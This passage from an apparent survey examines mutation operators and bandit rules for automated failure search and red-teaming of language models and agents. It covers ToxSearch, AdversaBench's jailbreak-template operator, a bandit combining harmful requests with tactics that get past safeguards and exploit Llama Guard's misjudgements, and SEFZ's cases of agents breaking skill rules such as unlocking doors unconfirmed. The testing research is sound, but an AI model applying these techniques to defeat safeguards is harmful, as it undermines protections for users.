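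Putting the words low, medium and high in the prompt alone had no visible effect. The average rank correlation between requested and measured size was 0.018, compared with 0.310 after the first stage and 0.824 after the second. The three sizes still overlapped, so the model controls the size of its edits only roughly. At the low setting, 86% of its edits adjusted a number in the strategy, compared with under 1% at the high setting.

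Better control also made the search faster. Over 1,000 evaluations, the area under the curve of the best score so far averaged 751 with the fully trained model and 528 with the model trained only on the first stage. But on market data that the search had not used, the fully trained model's average score was slightly lower (0.448 versus 0.481).

Edit size was a poor guide to behaviour when a conventional operator edited code directly, with a rank correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.88 when the trained model made the changes in English.

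Applying the method to prompts would take many queries. Siper and colleagues could run every program on 36,000 hours of stored data without querying an outside system, but a tester of a language model would need at least one query for each prompt in tens of thousands of training pairs. A model trained on those pairs would let the tester request mostly small behavioural changes and occasionally a large one. Siper and colleagues chose the three sizes equally often, so they did not test such a heavy-tailed distribution.

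### When does a changed answer count as a failure?

In the library example, the assistant should change its answer after the operator inserts "not". If it still said yes, it would be wrong, even though the behavioural distance would be zero. A tester can update the expected answer along with the text, as STELLAR does when it compares the recommended venues with the mutated request. Some requirements, such as never revealing a password, apply to every input and need no update. But if the tester keeps the original answer as the standard, each change must preserve the meaning that answer depends on.

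In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built this condition into a search for rewritten exam questions that Qwen3-32B gets wrong. The search started from 241 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly. An automatic filter checked that each rewrite preserved the content that mattered to the task, sounded natural, left nothing out and didn't hint at the answer. The filter had no access to the model's answer to the rewrite. For each question, the search kept the four rewrites with the highest predicted risk and repeated the process for three more rounds.

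The risk score uses the model's internals, so the search is not black-box. The score combines the model's margin on the original question, how far the rewrite shifts the internal state at one layer, and how much that shift grows two layers later. Hu and colleagues looked at the answers only after the search had finished. The final rewrites failed 20.02% of the time, compared with 2.49% for rewrites the score had rated low-risk. Comparing the two ends of the scale overstates the benefit over unselected rewrites. The rewrites kept before the three extra rounds already failed 12.55% of the time.

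The change in token count, a crude measure of edit size, predicted failures barely better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, was 0.535, compared with 0.905 for the risk score.

Nobody checked all of these rewrites by hand, so the correct answer may have changed for some of the questions counted as failures. Zinkovich and colleagues checked their filter against 310 pairs of descriptions that people had labelled. A language model on its own accepted 95% of the valid paraphrases, but only 53% of the paraphrases it accepted were valid. It accepted riddles, such as a description of "the youngest person" in terms of lining everyone up by date of birth. The researchers then added a check on capitals and final punctuation, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.825. With these additions, the filter accepted only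 85% of the valid paraphrases, but 67% of those it accepted were valid.

Even when a filter removes most invalid rewrites, a large share of the reported failures can be false, because invalid rewrites are more likely to change the answer. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rewrites are valid and 2% of those cause a failure, while 80% of the 100 invalid ones change the answer. A filter that accepts 85% of the valid rewrites and 20% of the invalid ones lets through 765 valid rewrites and 20 invalid ones. About 15 of the valid rewrites and 16 of the invalid ones appear as failures, so about half of the reported failures are false. A tester should therefore check the reported failures by hand rather than a random sample of accepted rewrites.

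For multiple-choice questions, reordering the answer options is another easy way to check whether a rewrite has changed the correct answer. If it has, the model should appear to fail in every order. In another experiment with Qwen3-32B, Hu and colleagues tried four orders for each question. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. Changed meaning therefore probably doesn't explain most of those failures, but the model's mistakes depended on both the wording and the order of the options.

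## Which changes to a text find failures?

Text operators fall into five broad families, which differ in what they keep from the parent and what they cost.

- Local substitution replaces a word or a few characters and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. A program can do this from a dictionary without calling a model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, swaps an identity term for another of the same kind, such as one nationality for another.
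- Paraphrase and back-translation should keep the meaning but change the wording. A paraphrase takes one model call. Back-translation usually takes two, one into another language and one back.
- Additions keep the original request and attach something to it, such as another constraint or a distractor (a plausible but misleading detail). This takes one call, or none if the program uses a template.
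- Recombination takes material from two parents. A program can join their sentences without a language model, but merging their ideas takes a call.
- Free rewriting gives a language model a goal, and perhaps some earlier prompts, and lets it write what it likes. It takes one call, often with a long prompt.

Evaluating each valid child then takes a query to the tested system and at least one call to a judge, so applying the operator often takes less compute than the evaluation.

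A tester can also limit what a rewrite changes. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether a model sticks to an assigned role, has one operator that makes a simulated user more or less insistent and another that moves the same pressure to a different situation. Both keep the behaviour under test fixed, so a new failure shows that the same problem recurs.

### Twelve operators in a search for toxic replies

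*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) compared operators from all five families. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, both to write the prompts and to answer them. Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1. Each of the ten runs started from the same 100 harmful questions and lasted 50 generations.

In every generation, the search picked two or three parents, applied each of ten mutation operators to every parent, and applied two recombination operators to every pair. That makes 22 or 36 proposals per generation, or between 1,100 and 1,800 per run if each attempt yields one child. Each mutation operator therefore got 100 to 150 tries per run regardless of its earlier results, which makes the comparison fairer than if successful operators got more tries.

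The main measure of yield is the share of proposals that became elite, meaning they scored at least 70% of the best score so far. The second yield column leaves out duplicates and invalid proposals, which include refusals by the prompt-writing model, texts that are not questions, and failures to follow the instruction. The last column gives the standard deviation of the change in score from parent to child.

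| Operator | Invalid | Elite, all proposals | Elite, valid and new | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 0.12 |
| Synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 0.12 |
| Filling in a masked word | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 0.12 |
| Negation | 18.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 0.12 |
| Typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% | 0.12 |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 0.13 |
| Back-translation through Hindi | 20.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 0.13 |
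| Change of style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Added harmful concept | 39.3% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 0.13 |
| Joining similar sentences | 0% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 0.10 |
| Merging two prompts | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 0.09 |
| Free rewriting | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 0.11 |

A prompt can be elite without being a failing input. The 437 distinct elite prompts from all ten runs had an average toxicity score of 0.34, and the highest was 0.60. The yields therefore measure how often an operator produced a prompt that scored well relative to the best so far, not how often the model gave a reply most people would call toxic.

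Most of Shelar and Desell's printed examples start from the same 15-word question, so the sizes of the changes can be compared even though they did not measure distances. Each of the three word substitutions changed one word. The paraphrase took five word edits, back-translation took 14, and the change of style added 30 words. The typing errors altered ten of the 15 words, so character edits do not always make only a small change.

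An operator's name also doesn't reliably indicate what the operator preserves. In these examples, the paraphrase turned a question about avoiding manipulation into one about exploiting people, and the synonym operator replaced "avoid" with "manipulated".

### Did small changes work better?

In Shelar and Desell's results, word substitutions wasted fewer proposals but did not have a lower variance. The spread was between 0.09 and 0.13 for every operator, and slightly lower for free rewriting than for word substitutions. These results only partly support Shelar and Desell's conclusion that word substitutions offered the best balance of yield and variance, and their description of free rewriting as a high-variance method to use sparingly.

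Free rewriting also had the highest yield, both per proposal and per valid proposal. Because 44% of its proposals were invalid, it needed about 1.8 attempts to produce a valid prompt, compared with 1.05 for antonyms. These extra attempts matter little if the main limit is the number of queries to the tested system. Per query, free rewriting produced about twice as many elite prompts as word substitution.

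The researchers also saw it as a weakness of free rewriting that its children scored 0.18 lower than their parents on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other operators. But they measured free rewriting's drop from the most toxic of the ten prompts the operator had seen. They used the actual parent for the other mutations and the average of the two parents for recombination. The harder baseline may entirely explain free rewriting's larger drop.

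Free rewriting also had an advantage, because it was the only operator that saw the ten most toxic prompts and their scores. Its yield could come more from this information, or from closely imitating those prompts, than from the freedom to rewrite. A fairer test would show the same ten prompts to the paraphrase operator.

The differences in yield are also uncertain. Only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly in the share of all proposals that became elite. Filling in a masked word beat joining sentences, with a p-value of 0.000751, just under the threshold of 0.000758. Free rewriting had a larger lead over joining sentences, but that lead was not significant, so the yield of free rewriting probably varied a lot between runs. Invalid rates differed more clearly, with significant differences in 34 pairs.

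Some of the waste comes from how the researchers built an operator. A short program can add typing errors without model calls or refusals, so the 54% invalid rate is weak evidence about typing errors in general. None of the texts made by joining sentences were invalid, but only about 23% entered the population, probably because most of the rest were duplicates.

The results may also be specific to the tested model. When Shelar and Desell sent the elite prompts to six other small models, the average score fell from 0.342 to between 0.158 and 0.240. Some of this drop would probably also occur if the prompts were rerun on the original model, because each prompt had received only one reply and the search had kept the highest scores.

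For a similar small model, word substitution is a sensible default when invalid proposals waste a lot of resources. The figures don't justify restricting free rewriting to occasional use, particularly when each query to the tested system takes far more resources than writing a prompt.

### Why a language model has no known step distribution

With a Gaussian operator, a tester can calculate the chance of a long step before the search begins. A language model gives each possible child y of a parent x the probability

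```
P(y | x, c) = Π P(y_t | c, x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))
```

where c is the instruction and y_t is the token at position t. The chance of a step of length d is the sum of this probability over every text at distance d from the parent. There are far too many such texts to add up, and many services do not reveal the token probabilities anyway. The answer would also hold for only one parent, because x appears in every factor. This is why the tester has to measure the steps.

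Temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, does not set the step length either. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at T = 1 the model copies the parent's token with probability 0.9 at each of 15 positions, and otherwise chooses a single alternative. Then 79% of children contain at least one change, compared with 17% at T = 0.5 and 99% at T = 2. In a real model, an early change also alters the probabilities of all later tokens, so one unlikely word can lead to a completely different sentence.

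The instruction also affects how many different structures a model produces. In the program-mutation chains of *Mutation Without Variation*, asking for a small mutation led to an average of 1.7 different structures, and asking for exploratory modifications led to 140. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single structure in its most repetitive chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced 225 in its most varied one.

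Precise numerical instructions can go wrong too. *Optimizing Photonic Structures with Large Language Model Driven Algorithm Discovery* (2025) draws the percentage of code to change from the same power law as Doerr and colleagues. But its printed prompt limits the change to that percentage of the lines or one line, whichever is smaller. Taken literally, the prompt never lets the model change more than one line, however large the percentage. The researchers probably meant whichever is larger.

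A model may also fail to make the requested change. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) used a language model to help test software that checks digital signatures. Three operators that altered constraints found no violations, although each appeared in 191 to 235 test cases. The researchers attributed this to the model not carrying out the altered constraints faithfully. Finding no violations can therefore mean that the operator was not applied correctly.

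Repeating an operator does not necessarily take the search further from the original text. Two paraphrases in a row, for example, may bring it almost back to where it started. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and found that each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. For GPT-4o-mini, the average edit distance between the two was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern persisted when the researchers alternated between models or prompts. They kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which may have strengthened the pattern.

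Refusals by the prompt-writing model also alter the distribution of rewrites. If it refuses to write the most harmful ones, the rest will be milder than the instruction suggests. The tested model can also refuse, but this affects only the prompt's score. Shelar and Desell (2026) multiplied the score of a refused prompt by 0.85 in their follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. A tester should count the two kinds of refusal separately, because changing the prompt-writing model can reduce only the first kind.

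A model's forecasts of which of its proposals will succeed may help a tester save queries, but they can greatly overstate the chance of success. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tested such forecasts with a word-guessing game in which a model proposes words and is told how close each one is to a hidden target. Qwen-3 14B's forecasts gave its proposals an average 48% chance of being among the 100 words closest to the target, but only 10% were. Two other models overstated their chances by factors of 6.1 and 9.3. The forecasts were somewhat useful for ranking, since successful proposals received higher confidence than unsuccessful ones in roughly 63% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the model.

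One study gives indirect support for searching in small steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models in the same search loop on eight optimisation tasks. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final result. The best runs made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region. The support is only indirect because none of the tasks was a search for failures, where a tester usually wants several different kinds of result.

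### AdversaBench: five operators and five attempts

Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, looked for ordinary mistakes instead of toxic replies. The study used 45 starting prompts, or seeds, with 15 each for reasoning, following instructions and using tools. The target was again Llama 3.1 8B. Each seed allowed up to five attempts with these operators:

- rephrasing the task
- injecting a distractor
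- changing the role in which the model should answer
- adding conflicting constraints
- wrapping the task in a jailbreak template, a standard text meant to get past a model's safeguards

Three judge models voted on every reply, and a fourth settled any split. Each attempt therefore took at least five model calls, only one of which produced the new prompt.

All 45 seeds led to a confirmed failure within five attempts. But the published counts by operator add up to only 30, so they appear to come from an earlier pilot with 30 seeds.

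| Operator | Attempts | Confirmed failures | Reasoning | Instructions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 16 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Role change | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Added constraints | 11 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rephrasing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Jailbreak template | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Some of the zeros in this table mean that the search never tried the operator. All four attempts at rephrasing succeeded, but all were on instruction-following seeds, so its success rate on other seeds is unknown. Four successes are also weak evidence, because an operator that works half the time would succeed on all four attempts one time in 16.

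The gaps arose because the search chose an operator at random only 20% of the time and otherwise repeated the one with the best record in each category. With so few seeds, an early success could keep one operator in use while others went untried. Khandelwal did not test other exploration rates.

Khandelwal reports that distractors worked every time on reasoning and tool use but had an average reward of only 0.33 on following instructions. That average conflicts with the table, because if distractors always worked in the other two categories, all seven of their unsuccessful attempts were on following instructions, where they had no successes. The average may come from the full set of 45 seeds. Both the average and the table suggest that distractors suit some tasks much better than others, but neither gives a reliable success rate.

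The success of adding constraints is also hard to interpret. This operator deliberately added requirements that conflict with others, but the expected behaviour for each seed stayed fixed. A model that follows the new requirement may break the old one, and the judges would count a failure even if no reply could satisfy both.

### Does one operator prepare the way for another?

Most of the evidence about operator sequences comes from instruction-following seeds, because they took an average of 2.4 attempts, compared with 1.1 in the other two categories. Khandelwal identified three pairs in which the second operator always succeeded: added constraints followed by a jailbreak template, a distractor followed by added constraints, and two role changes in a row.

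The paper gives no counts for these pairs, but the counts must be small. The pilot made 46 attempts on 30 seeds, which leaves only 16 transitions from one attempt to the next. The search used a jailbreak template only twice, so the pair ending in that template occurred at most twice. Half of the 16 later attempts succeeded, so a pair that occurred once or twice could easily have succeeded every time by chance.

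The search also switched to a different prompt-writing model, GPT-4o-mini, from the second attempt onwards. A success after a switch could come from the new model, the new operator or another try. The paper is also unclear about whether each operator changed the previous prompt or started again from the seed, because it describes one five-attempt sequence as stacking but defines some operators as acting on the seed. If each attempt started again from the seed, the second operator did not build on the first one's changes.

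Still, an operator that never finds a failure by itself can be valuable. Suppose operator B succeeds 2% of the time on ordinary prompts, so it needs 50 queries on average. Operator A never causes a failure, but one in five of its changes produces a prompt on which B succeeds 20% of the time. If the search can identify those prompts from the judge's score, it needs five queries for A and five for B on average. Dropping A because it finds no failures itself would make the search five times slower.

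In ToxSearch, an operator can contribute indirectly to finding elite prompts, because non-elite children can still become parents. About 84% of the antonym operator's proposals entered the population as non-elite prompts. Some of these may have led to elite prompts later, but each operator's yield counts only the elite prompts for which it made the final change.

Removing an operator and rerunning the whole search is one way to measure how much it contributes. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) did this in a search for failures in AI agents that store information between conversations. Removing any one type of mutation reduced the number of failures found. Among the changes to user requests, those that asked about a different stored fact contributed most. Changes that preserved the meaning expanded the search less, but they probed types of failure that the others missed.

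Removing one operator can understate its importance when another does much the same job. If synonym replacement and masked-word replacement can each help a later operator find the same failure, removing either one may change little, while removing both could hurt the search badly. A more direct way to test whether one operator helps a later one is to apply the later operator to the same seeds with and without the first, using the same prompt-writing model and the same total number of queries.

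## Does adapting the mix of operators help?

Since no operator is best on every landscape, most searches use several. A tester can set the mix in four ways.

- A fixed mixture uses each operator with a constant probability. Power-law mutation is one example, because it mixes many mutation rates and learns nothing.
- A schedule follows a plan made in advance. The Square Attack follows one when it shrinks its squares.
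- A rule tied to the parent's score might make large changes while the score is low and small ones once it is close to the failure threshold.
- A learned choice changes the probabilities according to each operator's results during the run. Researchers call this adaptive operator selection.

Step-size control, such as the one-fifth success rule, also uses results from the run, but it adjusts a single operator instead of choosing among several.

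An even mixture of operators is a fairly strong baseline. With K operators, it gives the best one 1/K of the queries, so using that operator alone can find at most K times as many failures if the success rates stay constant. For example, if one operator finds a failure in 2% of queries and another in 0.5%, then over 200 queries the better operator alone finds four failures on average, and an even mixture finds 2.5. A mixture can also beat its best operator used alone if one operator produces inputs that another can change into failing ones.

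### Adjusting to the current input

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested Pylot, a self-driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Its search looks for failures in which only one chosen module makes errors. It favors parents with large errors in that module and small errors in the others, and uses this feedback to switch between fine Gaussian changes and coarser ones. The search needs every module's output, so it is not black-box.

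MoDitector found 216.7 single-module failures (presumably an average over repeated runs), compared with 79.0 for the best rival method. This is weak evidence that switching between fine and coarse changes helps, because MoDitector also used different feedback and selected parents differently. The rivals also weren't looking for single-module failures. In a preliminary experiment, 190 of the 265 failures found by BehAVExplor, one of the rivals, were not single-module failures.

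### Which operator gets the credit?

Learning which operator to choose requires a reward for each use, and deciding which operator gets the reward is called credit assignment. The simplest rule gives a reward of 1 if the new input fails and 0 otherwise. When failures are rare, nearly every reward is 0.

Rewarding the child's score gives more information, but it also credits the operator for starting from a good parent. If one operator lowers a score from 0.7 to 0.6 and another raises a score from 0.1 to 0.3, the first gets the larger reward. Rewarding the improvement over the parent corrects this, but it puts operators at a disadvantage when the search happens to apply them to strong parents, which have less room to improve.

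If only the last operator gets credit, an operator that makes useful changes for later operators to build on gets none, and the search stops using it. The search could pass half of each reward back to the operator that produced the parent, and a quarter to the one before that. This would also reward operators that happened to come earlier but contributed nothing.

The tester must also decide what to divide the rewards by. In ToxSearch, back-translation produced more elite prompts per proposal than joining sentences did, but fewer per valid new prompt. If queries to the tested system are scarce, the relevant measure is the number of elite prompts per valid new prompt.

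### Three bandit rules

Choosing operators in this way is a bandit problem, in which a search divides its trials among options while learning which pays best. Let n_i be the number of times the search has used operator i, m_i its average reward, and t the total number of uses. After operator i earns a reward r between 0 and 1, the search updates its record:

```
n_i ← n_i + 1
m_i ← m_i + (r − m_i) / n_i
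```

Epsilon-greedy usually picks the operator with the best average so far:

```
with probability ε:  pick any operator at random
otherwise:           pick the operator with the largest m_i
```

UCB1 tries every operator once. It then adds a bonus to each average, which is larger for operators with fewer uses:

```
pick the operator with the largest m_i + √(2 ln t / n_i)
```

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each operator's success rate. It usually starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

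```
draw θ_i from Beta(a_i, b_i) for every operator
pick the operator with the largest θ_i
for the chosen operator:  a_i ← a_i + r,  b_i ← b_i + 1 − r
```

The three rules can lead to very different choices from the same record. Suppose the search has used two operators 100 times each, and the first has found two failures while the second has found one. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 picks the first operator 95% of the time. Thompson sampling draws from Beta(3, 99) and Beta(2, 100) and picks the first about 69% of the time. UCB1 gives each operator a bonus of about 0.33, which is much larger than the difference of 0.01 between their averages, so the search keeps using the two almost equally.

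### Why the rewards drift

The standard versions of these rules assume that an operator's average reward stays constant, but in a search it usually changes because the parents change. In the earlier example with four settings of ten values each, one operator changes a single setting and another changes two. The table shows the probability that each operator raises the number of correct settings.

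| Settings still wrong | Change one | Change two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0% |

The two-setting operator is nearly twice as good at first but useless by the end. An average over the whole run would still include its early successes long after they stopped being relevant.

A search can give old results less weight by replacing 1/n_i in the update with a constant, such as 0.1. The average then follows recent rewards, but it is only about as precise as an average of 19 trials. If an operator finds a failure in 2% of trials, about two in three sets of 19 trials contain no failure. When rewards are rare, the search therefore can't both adapt quickly and estimate each operator's success rate accurately.

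Drift is also the reason to give every operator a minimum probability. If q_i is the probability that the learning rule would assign, a search with K operators can use

```
p_i = p_min + (1 − K · p_min) · q_i
```

With five operators and a minimum of 5%, the leader gets at most 80% of the queries, and each of the others gets at least ten of every 200 on average. The search can then detect when an operator that was useless early on becomes useful. Epsilon-greedy has a built-in minimum of ε/K. In AdversaBench this minimum was 4%, which is fewer than two of the pilot's 46 attempts.

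### How many trials does a choice need?

To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂ at 5% significance with 80% power, a tester needs roughly this many trials of each operator:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

For rates of 2% and 0.5%, this gives about 860 trials per operator, or more than 1,700 queries for both. With a budget of 200 queries, each operator gets only 100, and the better one finds more failures 73% of the time, ties 19% of the time, and finds fewer 8% of the time. If the 200 queries are split among ten operators, each gets 20 trials, and an operator with a 2% success rate has a 67% chance of finding no failures.

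A bandit can be useful without statistically significant evidence of which operator is better, because it finds more failures on average whenever it favours the better one. But the benefit is small at this budget. Suppose the search tries each operator 50 times, then uses the other 100 queries on whichever has found more failures, choosing at random if they tie. It picks the better operator 73% of the time and finds about 2.8 failures on average, compared with 2.5 for the even mixture.

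A graded reward could reduce the number of trials needed to compare operators. If two operators' average rewards differ by half a standard deviation, about 63 trials of each are enough, which fits within 200 queries. But the difference may be smaller. In ToxSearch, most operators' average changes in score were within about 0.02 of one another. A difference of 0.02 is a sixth of the typical standard deviation and would take about 565 trials per operator to detect. The operator with the higher average may also produce fewer of the extreme scores that count as failures.

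Software fuzzers can run far more trials. At 1,000 runs per second, 860 trials of each of 16 operators would take 14 seconds. MOPT, a 2019 extension of the AFL fuzzer, learns how often to use each of AFL's edits. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves candidate probabilities for the edits towards the best values found so far, judged by how many interesting new inputs the edits produce. But it is harder to tell which edits helped, because AFL applies several before each run.

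### Five arms for testing agent skills

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, used Thompson sampling with a much smaller budget. Their tool, SEFZ, searches for harmless requests that lead an AI agent to break the rules of a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. For example, one smart-home skill required the agent to ask for confirmation before unlocking a door, but the agent unlocked it immediately after an ordinary request.

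SEFZ has 16 operators, which a language model uses to rewrite one of the user's messages. One makes the reply to a confirmation request ambiguous, and another adds urgency. The bandit chooses among five groups of operators, and operators in the same group share a record. A run lasts at most 50 episodes, so each group gets at most ten tries on average, whereas 16 separate operators would get about three each.

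The reward combines progress towards a failure with novelty:

```
r = 0.7 · progress + 0.3 · novelty
```

For a rule against deleting files without confirmation, progress is 1/3 if the agent handles the user's request, 2/3 if it also deletes a file but asks first, and 1 if it deletes the file without asking. Novelty is the share of features in the agent's record of actions that did not appear in any earlier run. If the agent asks before deleting and a fifth of the features are new, the reward is 0.53. Thompson sampling then adds 0.53 to a_i and 0.47 to b_i, so the search can use near misses as well as failures. Measuring progress requires a record of the agent's tool calls, which a black-box tester normally doesn't see.

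The reward has some weaknesses. Progress is the highest value over all the skill's rules, so when a seed already breaks one rule, any operator that leaves the failure intact can get a high reward. Novelty tends to fall for every operator as the search continues. SEFZ also adds a bonus of 50 for a first violation and 10 for a repeat. The program must rescale this bonus or use it outside the Beta update, because a reward of 50 would subtract 49 from b_i.

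SEFZ found violations in 120 of 402 skills. Li and colleagues also ran several versions on a sample of 50 skills.

| Version | Skills with a violation | Episodes to first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full SEFZ | 17 | 5 |
| No record of earlier attempts when writing new messages | 12 | 6.5 |
| No bandit | 11 | 9 |
| Fixed paraphrase templates | 8 | 14 |

The version without the bandit also chose its goals at random, so the gap between 17 and 11 may not come entirely from operator choice. It could also be partly due to chance. The p-value is 0.03 if full SEFZ found violations in every skill where the version without the bandit did, and 0.11 if full SEFZ missed two of those skills. Still, this is the most relevant positive result for a tester with a small budget, and SEFZ sensibly combines a graded reward with a small number of arms.

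### Cautious and aggressive choices

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, by Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), tests learning on a much larger set of options. Their system combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics for getting past a model's safeguards. A language model turns the combination into a prompt, and Llama Guard 2 judges whether the target's reply is unsafe.

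There are about 672 million combinations, so the search cannot learn about each one separately. It uses a contextual bandit, which predicts rewards from features of the options and can therefore apply what it learns about one combination to similar ones. The features are sentence embeddings reduced to ten numbers per text, and a neural network with 2,201 weights makes the predictions. On each turn, the search draws 500 random combinations, samples a predicted reward for each from a Gaussian, and uses the combination with the highest sampled reward.

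A parameter λ controls how quickly the search becomes confident. For a network with a single weight, the variance of the sampled reward would be

```
g² / (1 + S/λ)
```

Here g is how strongly the prediction depends on the weight, and S is the sum of g² over past trials. When S reaches 1, the variance has halved with λ = 1, but has fallen by a factor of 101 with λ = 0.01. Zymet and colleagues used λ = 1 for a cautious version, which they call "subtle". For their aggressive version, they used 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models.

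They compared both with randomly combining the same texts, in runs of 10,000 trials. Lower similarity in the table means the successful requests were more varied.

| Target | Measure | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Success rate | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| | Different successful requests | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| | Average similarity | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.237 |
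| Llama-3-70B | Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| | Different successful requests | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| | Average similarity | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Success rate | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |
| | Different successful requests | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |
| | Average similarity | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.240 |

The aggressive bandit had by far the highest success rate, but its successes were more alike. On Llama-3-70B, it succeeded 4,500 times with only 1,052 different requests. The cautious bandit succeeded about a third as often but with 1,321 different requests. The cautious bandit also beat random combination on both measures against every target, with almost no loss of variety.

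In the aggressive run on Mistral-7B, the successes gradually became more alike. Their average similarity was 0.147 among the first 500 and 0.332 among the last ones. In the cautious run, it stayed between 0.148 and 0.159. A tester who wants a varied set of failures could therefore use the cautious setting or stop an aggressive run early.

These comparisons isolate the learned choice better than the SEFZ experiment does, because the prompt-writing model, target and judge stayed the same. But the bandit had an extra rule against reusing a successful combination. It also chose material for new prompts, not operators to apply to a parent. Since it learned from Llama Guard's verdicts, some of its gain could come from learning which prompts Llama Guard misjudges.

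The results don't show that learning would help in the earlier example, with 200 queries and a success rate of 2%, because every run used 50 times that budget and random combination already succeeded at least 8.8% of the time. But a tester may be able to learn on another system first. The bandits trained on Mistral-7B reached success rates of 18.4% (cautious) and 25.4% (aggressive) on Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random combination. If the first system is free to query, learning on it could save many queries to the second.

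### Choosing among specialised generators

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten models with reinforcement learning to write unsafe prompts, each in a particular style such as slang or role play, and used epsilon-greedy and UCB to choose among them. An ablation against Llama-3.1-8B separated the effect of the training from that of the epsilon-greedy choice. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded.

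| Prompt writers | Random style | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added 12.4 percentage points without the training but only 2.9 with it. The test set was probably the 104 instructions held out from AdvBench, so the smaller gain amounts to about three instructions. Choosing among generators may help little once they are all fairly good. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so some counted successes may have been harmless replies.

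Ziakas and colleagues suggest that a tester can diagnose a model's weaknesses from the styles the bandit uses most. But their two rules for choosing styles often led to different results. On GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects 71% of the time, while UCB used them 10% of the time and used historical scenarios most. Epsilon-greedy may have fixed on a style that happened to succeed early. A tester should therefore try each style equally often before concluding that a model is especially vulnerable to one. The researchers also warn that a small query budget may not let the bandit find the best generator.

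### When useful rewards are rare

The clearest contrary evidence comes from skill revision, not failure search. In *StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly revised written instructions to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's performance. In each round, a selector chose one of three search strategies: revise the current instructions directly, keep refining a separate draft, or write several versions and compare them. In the proposed method, Sonnet is the selector and chooses after reading a summary of recent mistakes and the results of earlier strategies.

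Liu and colleagues replaced this selector with three bandit rules that used only the results. A strategy received a reward of 1 if it produced new instructions good enough to replace the current ones, 0.5 if the program saved them for a final comparison, and 0 otherwise. The table gives test scores out of 100 on tasks involving document images, mathematics, web pages and spreadsheets.

| Selector | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages | Spreadsheets |
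|---|---|---|---|---|
| StraTune | 92.12 | 65.88 | 47.49 | 56.43 |
| Best single strategy | 91.92 | 63.03 | 47.34 | 55.00 |
| Rotation | 91.74 | 65.40 | 46.06 | 52.14 |
| Replay of StraTune's choices | 92.00 | 51.66 | 46.18 | 53.21 |
| Random choice | 91.10 | 63.98 | 46.58 | 52.50 |
| Thompson sampling | 91.41 | 45.02 | 46.07 | 53.57 |
| UCB1 | 90.92 | 38.39 | 46.02 | 53.21 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 91.94 | 55.45 | 46.09 | 49.64 |

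On every dataset, all three bandits scored below StraTune's own selector, and none beat the highest score among the single strategies, the rotation and the replay. Thompson sampling did narrowly beat the replay on spreadsheets. On mathematics and web pages, all three bandits did worse than random choice.

Each run accepted at most two revisions, so the bandits had almost nothing to learn from. On mathematics, UCB1 used the three strategies 6, 6 and 5 times, about as expected given its large exploration bonus. Epsilon-greedy mostly repeated the first strategy that earned a reward, using direct revision in 27 of 30 rounds on web pages and 18 of 22 on spreadsheets. The same could easily happen in a failure search with a few dozen queries and a yes-or-no judge.

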